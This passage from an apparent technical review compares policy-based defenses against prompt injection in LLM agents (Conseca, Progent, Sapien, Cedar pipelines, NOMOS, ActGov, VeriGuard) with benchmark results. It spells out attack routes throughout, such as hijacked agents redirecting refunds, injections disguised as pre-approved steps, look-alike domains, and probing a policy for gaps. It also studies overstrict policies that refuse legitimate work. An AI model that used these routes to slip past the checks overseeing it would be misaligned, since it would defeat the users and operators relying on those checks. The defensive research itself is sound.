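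The objection applies less to a system whose users never see the policy. The researchers wrote all the rules in the published tests of FIDES, and a company could have its staff do the same. Willison himself hopes for a version of CaMeL with well-chosen defaults and a clear interface. Good defaults would cover most of what the office assistant does with mail, but the assistant would still have to ask the user about the refund, because which customer she has in mind can't be set by default.

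People who assemble their own agents are in a harder position. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published two months after his post on CaMeL, Willison described CaMeL as an approach for application developers and regretted that it doesn't help end users.

### Can organisations reuse the rules they already have?

Companies can reply that they don't need users to write policies. Their databases already record who may see and do what, as do the identity systems that hold each employee's account, groups and roles. Administrators maintain these records anyway, so an agent could follow them.

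Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, develop the most detailed proposal along these lines, which they call data flow control. They recall that programmers used to check data validity and access rights separately in each application, until database systems took over both jobs. They want databases to do the same for agents. An administrator or subject expert, rather than the agent's developer, would write a rule once, and the database would apply it to every agent that sends a query. They don't think human approval of every action would work, because people tire of requests and few are qualified to judge them.

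One of their rules protects privacy in statistics by letting members of the public see a figure only if it draws on the records of at least three people. The database rewrites each query to also count the people behind each row of the answer and drop any row with fewer than three. The rule identifies members of the public by looking up each person's role in the existing table of users. In early tests, these checks added almost no time to most queries in a standard set.

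Summers and colleagues say that their examples need more than access control. An access rule can let somebody read a table, but it can't specify how many people's records an answer must combine. So the company can reuse its existing table of users, but somebody still has to write new rules about where data may flow.

The refund example shows how much existing access rules leave out. They cover the user's right to see the account and make payments, perhaps up to a limit or only to approved suppliers. An agent that works in her name inherits these rights, so it may pay anyone she could pay. The rules don't cover the reference text on incoming payments. The company never needed a rule against letting that text determine the payee, because it relied on its bookkeeper to be suspicious if a payer wrote "send all refunds to this account instead". Email rules have the same gap. They correctly allow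 the user to read her mail and write to outsiders, but the company never had to specify whether a stranger's message may influence what she sends.

Summers and colleagues offer a rule against prompt injection that they call conservative. Every row in the database carries a mark that shows whether it has passed a check. Rows written by users or agents start unmarked, and the database withholds any answer that depends on an unmarked row. For the refund, the rule fails in one of two ways. If the payment is unmarked because it contains the payer's reference, the database hides it and the assistant can't find out whom to refund. If somebody checks and marks the row, the model receives the reference as safe text. They suggest user validation or pattern matching as checks, but an attacker can word an instruction so that a pattern misses it.

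Their rules for business processes suit the refund much better. In their example, a new user's status may change only from "created" to "verified", and the database rejects any other change. They suggest similar rules for purchase orders and invoices. A company could likewise let a payment's status change only from "received" to "refunded", and have the accounting system return the money to the account it came from. The agent would choose which payment to refund but wouldn't supply an account number or an amount. A hijacked agent could still refund the wrong customer, but it couldn't send the money to an attacker who hadn't paid anything.

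Many companies will already have some of these process rules, either in their accounting software or as unwritten practice among their bookkeepers. They seem more useful for agents than access rules, because they limit what may happen to a payment no matter who asks or why. But they work only for actions that follow a fixed procedure, and a task such as summarising Project X has no table of permitted steps.

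The database can't enforce a policy on a bank transfer or an email that never passes through it, and Summers and colleagues leave tools outside the database as an open problem. Databases, operating systems and agent software each represent data flows differently, and some tools don't track them at all.

Policies would still need maintenance, too. Summers and colleagues expect administrators to write hundreds or thousands of rules, and millions may accumulate if every employee can set conditions on the use of their own data. They also leave open how so many rules would interact, and the students on the file server struggled with conflicts between only a handful.

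The reply still relieves users of much of the burden at a company that has a database and staff to maintain it. But a person who connects an agent to her own mailbox and bank account has no administrator and no existing rules, so Willison's objection applies to her in full.

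## Policies that a language model writes for each task

A user without an administrator could have a language model write her policies. The model would write rules for each request as she makes it, and the monitor would drop them when the task ends. Unlike a static policy, a task-specific one doesn't have to suit both a refund and an inbox summary. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), a paper from Google, proposed this design and called it Conseca.

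### Conseca

The model that writes the policy is called the policy generator. In Conseca, it receives the user's request, the tools' documentation, and any context the developer has decided to trust. In the prototype, this context included email addresses and the names of files and folders, but not the contents of emails or files. For each tool, the generator states whether the agent may use it, sets a condition on the arguments, and adds a sentence explaining why. A deterministic monitor then checks every call against this policy.

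In one example, Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The generated policy forbids deleting mail. It allows sending if the sender is Alice, the recipient has an address at work.com and the subject contains "urgent".

This policy is sensible but has flaws. Its explanation limits recipients to a list of people at work, but its condition accepts any address at work.com. As printed, the condition also accepts longer domains that start with "work.com", which an outsider could set up. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest a simpler language for conditions, and they rely on experts, perhaps automated ones, to check that explanations and conditions agree.

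In a test of the prototype with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, the agent completed an average of 14.0 of 20 office tasks without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a static policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none under one that forbade all changes. The security test used one planted email with instructions to forward all messages about urgent vulnerabilities. With Conseca, the monitor blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to carry out any request in urgent emails. This shows that Conseca can block an attack, but one attack is too few to measure how reliably it does so.

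Tsai and Bagdasarian note that the policy can only be as good as the generator's understanding of what the user wants. A generator that can't read the user's email can't predict what "carry out the tasks in my manager's email" will require. Conseca also checks each call separately. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that a hijacked agent could anticipate the policy and reach its goal through a series of calls that each look harmless.

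### Progent updates the policy as the task goes on

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the generator revise the policy after the agent has read something. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on the arguments. The monitor blocks any call that matches no rule. In their example, the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

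1. From the request alone, the generator allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack. The generator proposes allowing three more tools. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the generator restricts messages to that name. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
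4. A recent email contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the generator falls for it and proposes allowing the email tool, that is another widening, which the approver can refuse.

A solver, not a language model, decides which updates widen the policy. Write A(*P*) for the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* takes effect without approval only if

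A(*P′*) ⊆ A(*P*).

The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, even if an attacker controls the generator. This guarantee depends on the first policy and on whoever approves changes that widen the permissions.

With GPT-4o as both agent and policy generator, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues had the software approve every update that widened the policy. The solver's check therefore stopped nothing, and the 1.0% mostly reflects how well the generator judged what it read. The first policy, without updates, already brought the rate down to 2.5%. When a person with good security awareness reviewed the first policy and every widening, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed such a review.

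Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both agent and generator. They ran eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, three times each. They also wrote an adaptive attack that presents the malicious action as a necessary, pre-approved step so that the generator will add it to the policy.

| Setting | Attacks succeeding, no defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
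|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The workspace tasks are uninformative because the model ignored the injections there even without a defense. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the adaptive attack may have done worse than the standard one because its gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey. So the 2.6% may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defense. They didn't try attacks optimized against the model's internals, or attacks that use only tools the policy already allows. Under the standard attack, Progent also reduced completed tasks from 45.2% to 27.1% and increased the number of model calls per task about 15-fold.

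Policies are harder to generate when the agent has more tools. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built *AgentDyn*, a benchmark of 60 longer tasks in which the agent has about 33 tools on average, compared with 20 in AgentDojo. Progent completed far fewer of these tasks, which they attribute to the difficulty of writing accurate rules for so many tools.

### What a Sapien policy can express

In Progent's example, a model reads the result of the Slack lookup and copies the name into a rule. Sapien, a newer system from Google, has the model write the check before the agent has read anything, and ordinary code applies it to the data later. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many tasks need checks like this. Its example is refunding whoever sent the user money last week. A policy for this task can require the agent to list the transactions first and then pay only a sender and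 an amount that appear among them.

A Sapien policy describes the permitted sequences of tool calls, using the notation of regular expressions:

```
read_file . send_email       the first call, then the second
find_contact + read_file     either call, but not both
read_inbox*                  repeated calls, or none at all
task_1 || task_2             both, with their steps mixed in any order
```

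The monitor allows a call only if the calls so far, including the new one, could begin a permitted sequence. The policy can also store a call's result under a name, written with an @ sign, and test a later argument against it. Such a test is a predicate, a short Python function that the generator writes together with the policy.

Each predicate receives the value of only one argument, along with any stored results. For the refund, one predicate would check the recipient and another the amount. Suppose an attacker pays in one cent and a customer pays in $400. A hijacked agent could then send $400 to the attacker, because the list includes him as a sender and $400 as an amount. The handwritten refund rule avoided this by checking the amount against the payment from the same account.

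The generator can also leave a hole in a policy and fill it later. If the user asks the agent to do the tasks on her online to-do list, the first policy allows only the call that fetches the page, followed by a hole. The generator then reads the page and fills the hole with a policy for the tasks listed there. Otherwise, the first policy would have to allow every tool from the start. For properties that code can't test, a predicate may ask a language model a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a particular file. An attacker may fool this model, but its answer can only block calls that the rest of the policy would have allowed.

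The monitor sometimes has to keep several interpretations of the same history. Suppose the agent must forward Acme's invoice and reply to Bob, and each job starts with a search of the inbox. The first search could belong to either job, so the monitor keeps both possibilities. When the agent later proposes to forward a message, the predicate checks whether the message is Acme's invoice. The monitor drops any interpretation in which the message isn't Acme's invoice, and refuses the call if no interpretation remains.

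### Paying the Acme invoice

Tiffany and colleagues also use the request "Pay my Acme invoice". With invented tool names, a policy for it could look like this:

```
list_invoices@inv . pay(vendor="Acme", amount=PREDICATE(on_acme_invoice))

def on_acme_invoice(amount):
    return any(i.vendor == "Acme" and i.amount == amount
               for i in inv.result)
```

Suppose the list contains a $1,200 invoice from Acme and a $300 invoice from a cleaning firm, and an attacker has hijacked the agent.

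- If the agent tries to pay before listing the invoices, the monitor refuses because the calls are in the wrong order.
- If it tries to pay the cleaning firm, the monitor refuses because the policy fixes the vendor as Acme.
- If it tries to pay Acme $9,000, the predicate finds no Acme invoice for that amount.
- If it pays Acme $1,200, the monitor allows the call and then refuses a second payment, because the sequence is complete.

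The first three are the failures that Tiffany and colleagues designed their own policy to block. A policy like this one can still allow an attack, because Sapien doesn't constrain arguments that the policy leaves out. If `pay` also takes an account number, the hijacked agent can send the $1,200 to the attacker's account and enter "Acme" as the vendor. The policy also relies on the invoice list being accurate. If outsiders can submit invoices under any name, an attacker can add a fake one from "Acme".

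### The test against a hijacked agent

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on AgentDojo and on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks with 32 applications and more than 600 tools. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve his goal. This separates the policy's protection from the model's own resistance, which most tests mix together by planting an injection and counting how often the agent obeys. They also assumed that the attacker could fool every judge, and that a policy written from text he controlled would allow everything. They trusted only the first policy and any later ones written from text he couldn't influence. Their test covers the attacks through permitted tools that Narisetty and colleagues left out.

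For comparison, the same models also wrote an allowlist for each task, which names the permitted tools but doesn't restrict their arguments or order. The table gives the percentage of attacks blocked. Because of cost, only Gemini 3.8 Flash ran all of Toolathlon, so the Toolathlon columns cover 20 randomly chosen tasks with 40 attacks.

| Model | AgentDojo, allowlist | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon, allowlist | Toolathlon, Sapien |
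|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4 | 93.4 | 30.0 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 | 93.2 | 35.0 | 77.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8 | 95.2 | 30.0 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8 | 94.8 | 22.5 | 85.0 |

Of all 212 Toolathlon attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash's Sapien policies blocked 64.6% and its allowlists blocked 32.4%. Allowlists do well on AgentDojo because most of its 949 attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. The Toolathlon attacks use the task's own tools, for example to call a rejected job candidate a "strong hire" in a summary the agent was asked to write.

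These figures depend on several of the researchers' own judgements. Toolathlon has no attacks, so they invented one or two attack goals for each task and decided which tools each attack needs. They counted an attack as blocked if the policy forbade any of those tools. Two automated checks could show that an attack succeeds, either by replaying a known attack or by having a model search for a way through. The researchers decided the remaining cases by hand, counting an attack as blocked if they judged that no permitted sequence of tool calls would work. An allowlist can block an attack only by forbidding a tool it needs, so Sapien's lead over allowlists probably depends a good deal on the cases decided by hand.

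The allowlists are also cruder than Conseca's policies, which restrict arguments, and their generator lacked the second pass that Sapien uses to correct mistakes. The comparison therefore can't show how much Sapien improves on Conseca itself.

Sapien reduced task completion only slightly. Depending on the model, the agent completed between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Sapien than with no policy. On the Toolathlon subset, the four models together completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without. Most losses came from wrong guesses about data the generator couldn't access. In one case, the predicate required "London Luxury Hotel", as the user had written it, but the name in the database was "London Luxury".

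Tasks take longer with Sapien. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, an average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds, including 148 to write the policy, compared with 577 with an allowlist and 548 with no policy. On AgentDojo's short tasks, the average rose from 12–62 seconds to 66–144, depending on the model, and writing the policy took about two-thirds of the time.

### Limits of the language and mistakes by the generator

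Tiffany and colleagues sorted the attacks that Sapien's policies allowed into three groups:

| Why the attack got through | AgentDojo | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Only the meaning of some text separates the attack from legitimate work | 82.1% | 84% |
| The generator wrote a looser policy than the language allowed | 1.8% | 16% |
| The generator left reading tools open so the agent could explore | 16.1% | none |

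The first group contains cases that the policy language cannot handle. No fixed test on the arguments can decide whether a summary is honest. The researchers assumed that the attacker fools any judge that tries to decide this, though judges might stop some of these attacks in practice. The group also includes requests that tell the agent to follow instructions in text the attacker can write. On AgentDojo, one attack goal that only asks the agent to output a sentence accounts for 36% of successful attacks, and no monitor of tool calls could block it.

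The second group contains the generator's mistakes. On Toolathlon, the policy often specified the folder or code repository that the agent could write to but not the exact file. On AgentDojo, one policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could change but not the new recipient. Another misspelled an argument's name, which left the real argument unrestricted. An automatic comparison with the tool's definition would have caught the misspelling.

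The percentages can make the generator look better than it is, because their base is only the attacks that got through. Pooled over the four models, about 223 of nearly 3,800 AgentDojo attacks got through, and 1.8% of those is four. On the full Toolathlon set, 75 of 212 attacks got through, and 16% of those is 12, or about 6% of all 212. The share of policies with mistakes is a different figure, because testing one or two invented goals per task will miss many mistakes, while an attacker would look for a gap in the specific policy he faces.

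The reading tools were left open deliberately. A stricter policy would have blocked one AgentDojo goal, which only requires the agent to visit a web address, but it could also have broken tasks in which the agent needs pages nobody foresaw.

### Vague requests and delegated ones

A correct policy can still allow harm if the request is vague. If the user asks the agent to "reply to Bob" and two Bobs have written to her, Sapien allows a reply to either, so an attacker can get a reply by calling himself Bob. A request to "handle my inbox" allows far more. Sapien writes the policy from the request as worded, though Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a later version could first ask the user what she meant.

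Requests that don't fully specify the task may be common. *AutoDojo* (2026) classifies only 18 of AgentDyn's 60 requests as fully specified. Another 30 leave a parameter open, such as a recipient, and 12 leave open which actions to take. Li and colleagues deliberately chose open-ended tasks for AgentDyn, so these proportions don't carry over to ordinary users' requests.

Other requests are clear, but the actions they require depend on what a page or an email says, as with the to-do list. A plan fixed in advance can't handle them. *DRIFT* (2025) identifies six such tasks in AgentDojo, and CaMeL completed none of them. Sapien's holes make these tasks possible, but the generator then has to read the page, so it is no longer isolated from outside text.

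Tiffany and colleagues reply that the user has delegated to the page as if she had typed its contents herself. An attacker who can edit her to-do list doesn't need a prompt injection, because he can add a task. This argument is convincing for a page that only she can edit, but weaker for content with several authors, such as an email from Alice that quotes a stranger's message, or a web page with comments. The user meant to delegate to Alice, but the generator also reads the stranger's words, and Tiffany and colleagues don't assume that it can resist an injection. Their security test counts every such case as a successful attack.

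Delegation does give an attacker fewer ways to change the policy. Until the agent fetches the page, it can do nothing else, and text in other emails can't change the policy. With Progent, by contrast, any tool result that prompts an update can lead the generator to propose new permissions, and only the approver can block them.

### A model guarding a model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to letting a model write the policy at all. The argument runs as follows:

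1. A guarantee requires a trusted base that behaves predictably. A conventional monitor is deterministic, and a cryptographic protocol fails only with a probability that somebody can bound.
2. The policy is part of the trusted base.
3. If a language model writes the policy, the trusted base depends on what that model outputs.
4. Nobody has a formal statement of which calls each request should allow, so nobody can prove that the model will write the right policy or bound how often it won't.
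5. The trusted base is therefore probabilistic, without a known bound, and so is the protection the user gets.

If the argument is right, these defenses have shifted trust from the agent's model to the model that writes the policies, although they were supposed to make it unnecessary to trust a language model.

Tiffany and colleagues anticipate the charge of circularity and reply that the two models work under different conditions. The agent reads text from strangers over many steps, while the generator reads only the request and the tool documentation, so an attacker cannot reach it. They add that translating a request into a policy is a narrower job than carrying out a long task, so the generator has fewer chances to deviate from it. They compare the generator to a program that uses its trusted starting instructions to determine which privileges it needs, then gives up the rest before opening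 data from the network.

I think this reply shows that an unpredictable generator is less dangerous than an unpredictable agent, though it doesn't refute any of the five steps. An attacker who can keep rewording an injection will eventually find one that works on the agent. Rewording doesn't help him against an isolated generator, which makes mistakes by accident and at the same rate whatever he writes.

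An attacker can still exploit the accidental mistakes a model makes when it writes a policy. Sapien puts the policy and its predicates into the agent's context to help it plan, so a hijacked agent can read them and look for a gap. An attacker could also run common requests through the same commercial model in advance and note which ones produce loose policies, since the model may well repeat its mistakes.

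The isolation has exceptions too. The generator reads outside text whenever it fills a hole in Sapien or updates a policy in Progent. Outside text can also reach it through the user's request, if she pastes in a stranger's words or if the agent's software presents a summary of the conversation as her message. Tool documentation can come from third parties, and the generator would read any instruction hidden there.

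Isolation doesn't help with the fourth step. Human policy authors can't satisfy it either, and the students who set permissions on a file server got most of their tasks wrong. But people write a static policy once, so others can review it and correct it after an incident. A generator writes a new policy for every request, and the agent usually acts on it before anyone has read it. Nobody has measured how often generated policies are too loose for ordinary requests. At a hypothetical rate of one in a hundred, an assistant that handles 5,000 requests a year would run about 50 of them under a loose policy, though each policy would last for only one task. Conseca and Progent can both ask the user to approve a policy first, but this risks approval fatigue.

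A few fixed rules can limit the damage from a bad policy. In Progent, an organisation can write general rules that apply before the generated ones, and a call that the general rules forbid stays forbidden whatever the generator writes. This protection covers only calls that somebody has explicitly forbidden. A call that no general rule mentions would be blocked under the general rules alone, but the generated policy can allow it. Shi and colleagues' claim that the combined policy never allows more than the general rules do is therefore wrong by their own definitions. In their AgentDojo tests, they forbade nothing in the general rules, so the results don't show how much a list of prohibitions would help.

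## Translating written rules into formal policies and checking the result

Most organisations already have written rules in their staff handbooks, the regulations they must follow and the system prompts they give their agents. A language model can translate such a document into a formal policy once, and people can review the translation before any agent runs under it. Policies generated for each request rarely get such a review. The organisation still has to check whether the formal policy matches the text, and whether the text matches what it wants.

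### From one sentence to one Cedar rule

Suppose the office's handbook contains the sentence "After reading untrusted mail, the assistant may send email only to people in the user's contacts." A model could translate it into Cedar, an open-source language for access rules from Amazon Web Services:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource
) when {
  context.has_read_untrusted &&
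  !context.contacts.containsAll(context.recipients)
};
```

The rule blocks an email if the agent has read untrusted mail and any recipient is missing from the contacts. The names after `context` stand for facts that the agent's software supplies with each call. Cedar keeps no history, so the software has to record whether the agent has read untrusted mail. Cedar denies anything that no rule permits, so a full policy would need another rule that permits email in general.

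Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a pipeline that writes Cedar rules from documents:

1. Ordinary code turns the tools' definitions into a schema, which lists every action and the data that comes with it.
2. A model reads the schema, the agent's system prompt, the tool definitions and the policy documents, and drafts the rules.
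3. A deterministic program, the "hard critic", looks for errors of form, contradictions, and rules that can never have an effect.
4. A language model, the "soft critic", compares the rules with the original text and scores them.
5. The objections go back to the first model, which drafts again.

Amazon has its own documentation on writing policies in natural language for Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents, which Mondl and colleagues cite.

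A check on a translated rule can establish one of four things:

- **Syntax.** The rule is well formed and refers only to things that exist. If the model had written `recipient` where the schema has `recipients`, this check would reject the rule.
- **Consistency.** The rule can apply in some situation and doesn't contradict the others.
- **Agreement with stated invariants.** The rules never permit anything that a separate formal statement forbids.
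- **Agreement with intent.** The rules allow and refuse what the organisation wanted.

The Cedar rule above passes the first two checks. It also passes the third if the invariant is written in terms of the contacts. It fails the fourth because the user's mail program adds everyone who emails her to the contacts.

Three other systems use a model to write drafts and a program to check them. Yu and colleagues built NOMOS, a compiler for policy documents. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checks draft policies with a solver before deployment. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), from Google, uses a program verifier.

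| System | What the model translates | What the deterministic check establishes | What stands in for a check of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar pipeline | System prompt, tool definitions and policy documents | Syntax and consistency | A second language model |
| NOMOS | A policy document | Syntax, and that each rule can work with the tools it governs | A vote among five drafts, and a replay of recorded runs |
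| ActGov | Tool specifications, ordinary tasks and recorded attacks | Agreement with preset security assertions | An administrator's review |
| VeriGuard | A security request in plain language | Agreement with conditions that a model drew from the same request | The user's answers to questions, or a model's guesses at them |

None of the four programs establishes agreement with intent. That part always falls to a person or a language model.

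### Cedar rules for a medical records agent

Mondl and colleagues tested their pipeline on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so they used one with 88 rules from an earlier study by Hong and colleagues, who had GPT-5.2 draft it and then extended it with a hazard analysis. Hong and colleagues had programmed 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues gave all 88 to their pipeline and replayed recorded runs of the agent through the resulting Cedar rules.

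In the runs protected by the hand-written checks, no call violated any of the 23 rules. The Cedar rules would still have blocked 167 of the 300 such runs on ordinary tasks and 42 of the 49 on tasks designed to provoke violations. Mondl and colleagues conclude that their Cedar rules cover substantially more of the written policy than the hand-written checks do.

An overstrict policy would also produce block rates like these. Among the ordinary runs, 86 tried to write to a patient's record, and the Cedar rules blocked 85 of them. A policy that forbade all writing would have blocked all 86. The researchers measured how much the rules block, but not whether an agent can still do its work under them. They also say that Cedar cannot block a run that never attempts a write, yet by their own counts, 82 of the 167 blocked runs contained no write attempt.

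Two rules fired more often than any others, 416 times each. One requires the agent to restate who the patient is before it writes, and the other requires a confirmation. The benchmark requires neither, so the recorded agents may have had no reason to do either. A live agent that learned why its call had failed might restate the patient's name, ask for confirmation and carry on. A replay can't show this, because the recorded agent never reacts to a refusal.

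The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, copy some of the rules from the program code of Hong and colleagues' server because the policy text didn't contain them. Of the 29 rules that blocked at least one call, 15 came from the text and 14 from the code. The researchers infer the wider coverage from the block rates, not from a count of the written rules that each system enforces, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

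The soft critic is the only part that checks meaning. In these tests it consisted of two calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rules. Because both models come from the same family, they may well misread a sentence in the same way. Mondl and colleagues report from field tests that policy authors tend to be too restrictive when the stakes are high, and warn that developers then turn the protection off.

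### Rules that cannot work

NOMOS asks a narrower question than the soft critic, namely whether each rule can function at all. It works in four passes, and only the second uses a model:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy document into clauses.
2. A model turns each clause into candidate rules by choosing conditions from a fixed list. It does this five times.
3. Ordinary code compares each candidate with the tools' definitions and repairs or rejects the defective ones.
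4. The compiler keeps the rules that a majority of the five drafts contain, and attaches the original clause to each.

Yu and colleagues used a small open model to compile the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated online shop. The model generated 79 candidate rules for the airline, 29 of them defective, and 53 for the shop, 7 of them defective. The shop's policy, for example, requires the agent to authenticate customers before doing anything else. The model drafted a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could not have served any customers. The third pass removed those two tools from the rule.

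To test what the third pass contributes, the researchers froze a set of candidates and compiled it with the checks turned off. In the output, 8 of the airline's 14 rules and 3 of the shop's 5 could not work. A larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake, so the checks are still necessary with a better model.

Some defective rules block nothing. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the model attached a condition about an argument named `recipient` to tools that have no such argument. The condition could never be true, so attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 cases. NOMOS can detect the mismatch and substitute a broader condition, which stopped all 15 attacks. But the broader condition also blocked so much ordinary work that the share of completed tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

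The checks look at one rule at a time. Two rules that each block the tool the other one needs will pass separately and deadlock together. The checks also can't tell whether a rule means what its clause means, and Yu and colleagues found three rules that passed with the wrong meaning:

- A telephone company's policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule forbade payment requests *while* a bill was overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one.
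- The airline's policy says that basic economy flights cannot be modified, but it lets these passengers change cabin. The compiled rule refused both.
- A travel policy allowed calendar events only with a title and participants that the user had requested. The compiled rule merely required that the user had asked for some change, and an attacker's event got through.

NOMOS caught the inverted rule by replaying recorded runs of an unprotected agent. For each rule and tool, it calculates the share of calls the rule would have refused in runs that completed their task, and it flags the pair if that share reaches 90%. The inverted rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. This test needs no specification, because the completed tasks are evidence of what the policy should allow. It did not flag the airline rule, which refused too few legitimate changes to reach the threshold. It also isn't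 built to find loose rules, such as the one for calendar events, because those refuse too few calls.

Despite these errors, the compiled rules reduced the share of record-changing calls that broke policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Yu and colleagues measured this with a separate, hand-written set of rules. Of the 40 violations that remained at the shop, 21 fell under two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. Checking only the compiled rules can't reveal such omissions. The compiler had drawn candidate rules from only 8 of the 12 sections of the shop's policy.

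### Asking a solver for a counterexample

ActGov's check is stronger, because it compares the whole policy with assertions that people have fixed beforehand. The system first reduces each proposed call to a short list of facts with a few possible values each, such as whether the tool sends data out, where an argument came from and whether the destination is trusted. The model drafts rules over these facts. For each assertion, the solver then looks for a case in which the policy breaks it. With *r* for a combination of facts and *v* for the decision to allow or refuse, it searches for

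some *r* and *v* such that *r* is possible, the policy decides *v* for *r*, and the assertion is false of *r* and *v*.

If the solver finds a case that violates an assertion, that case goes back to the model as a counterexample. A policy is eligible for deployment only when the solver finds no counterexample to any assertion, and an administrator then reviews it. Since the facts have finitely many values, the search covers every combination, including those nobody thought to test.

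The solver takes the assertions as given. If someone asserts only that the agent sends no email outside the contacts after reading untrusted mail, the contacts rule passes the check but still allows the leak.

The facts given to the policy also have to be right. Code computes some of them from the record of the run. Others require understanding text, so ActGov gets them from a language model while the agent is working. Zhang and colleagues limit this model to choosing among fixed values, such as possible origins for an argument, so an attacker can't make it issue a decision directly. But if the attacker can make it record his address as one the user supplied, the verified policy will reach the wrong decision, because the solver doesn't check whether the facts are true.

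In the main tests, GPT-5.5 drafted the policies over ten rounds, and people reviewed them. The researchers developed one policy on half of AgentDojo and another on half of AgentDyn, and tested each on the remaining cases of both benchmarks. The table gives percentages for an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Policy | AgentDyn, tasks completed | AgentDyn, attacks succeeding | AgentDojo, tasks completed | AgentDojo, attacks succeeding |
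|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 8.6 | 87.8 | 6.1 |
| Developed on the same benchmark | 60.0 | 0.7 | 75.5 | 0.0 |
| Developed on the other benchmark | 10.0 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 0.0 |

In the last row, both policies had passed the solver's checks, but they remained secure on unfamiliar tasks only because they refused most of the work. The checks didn't reveal this because an agent that does very little can easily satisfy security assertions. Zhang and colleagues say the outcome matches their security-first design, and they leave policies that keep working on unfamiliar tasks to future research. An organisation that installs new tools every month would notice the lost functionality sooner than a benchmark would show it.

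### When policy and specification have the same source

VeriGuard adds a proof about the policy's own code. It starts from a plain-language request such as "The agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses". One call to a model writes a policy as a Python function, and another writes formal conditions that the function must meet. A validation step lists ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, a model picks the most plausible reading. The system then generates and runs tests, and finally the Nagini verifier tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. When something fails, the model revises the function or the conditions and tries again.

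The verifier can find real programming errors. But the function, the conditions and the tests all come from a model's reading of one request. Suppose the model takes "company address" to mean any address that ends in "company.com". A simplified version of the function would be:

```
def policy(recipients):
    return all(r.endswith("company.com") for r in recipients)
```

The formal condition might be that the function returns "true" exactly when every recipient ends in "company.com". The verifier proves that the function meets this condition. The generated tests might check that the function accepts ana@company.com and rejects an address at another provider, and both tests pass. An attacker could then register notcompany.com and receive the mail. The model should have included the @ sign, but nothing in the process checks its interpretation of the written rule against anything else. Conseca's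 generator made a similar mistake when its condition accepted longer domains that began with "work.com".

In VeriGuard, the policy code and the formal conditions it is checked against are more likely to share a misreading of the written rules than if they were produced separately. The model is given the previous version of the code when it revises the conditions, and the model that writes the tests is given the code too. When a proof fails, VeriGuard can also change the conditions instead of the code.

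Write *m* for the chance that the model misreads a request when it writes the function, and *s* for the chance that the conditions then contain the same misreading. A misreading gets past the verifier with probability at least

*m* × *s*.

If *m* is 5% and *s* is 10%, this happens for 0.5% of requests, and the proof is a useful filter. If *s* is 90%, it happens for 4.5%, and the proof filters out very little. These values are invented, and Miculicich and colleagues don't measure either quantity. They do acknowledge that the verification's soundness depends on a user confirming by hand that the conditions match what was meant.

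VeriGuard's results leave unclear how much the proof adds. On Agent Security Bench, VeriGuard reduced attack success to zero with all four models tested. A simpler defense, in which a model read the same request and judged each action directly, also reached zero without code or a proof. VeriGuard's advantage was that agents completed more tasks, for example 63.3% against 40.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one by one, attack success reached zero before they added formal verification. The proof may still have prevented errors that this benchmark doesn't trigger.

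Having someone else write the specification reduces *s*, but not to zero. For example, the airline rule that wrongly refused cabin changes had the same mistake in both the compiled rules and Yu and colleagues' hand-written reference rules, so comparing the two sets could not have exposed it. The researchers found the error only when another model, which had the full policy and the conversations, disputed individual refusals and they checked those refusals against the policy.

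People who aren't programmers may find it easier to judge single decisions than formal conditions. Most users could say whether the agent may write to someone at notcompany.com, even though few could say whether a Python condition captures "company address". VeriGuard's validation step could include such a question, but only if the model detects the need for one.

### Agreement on every decision

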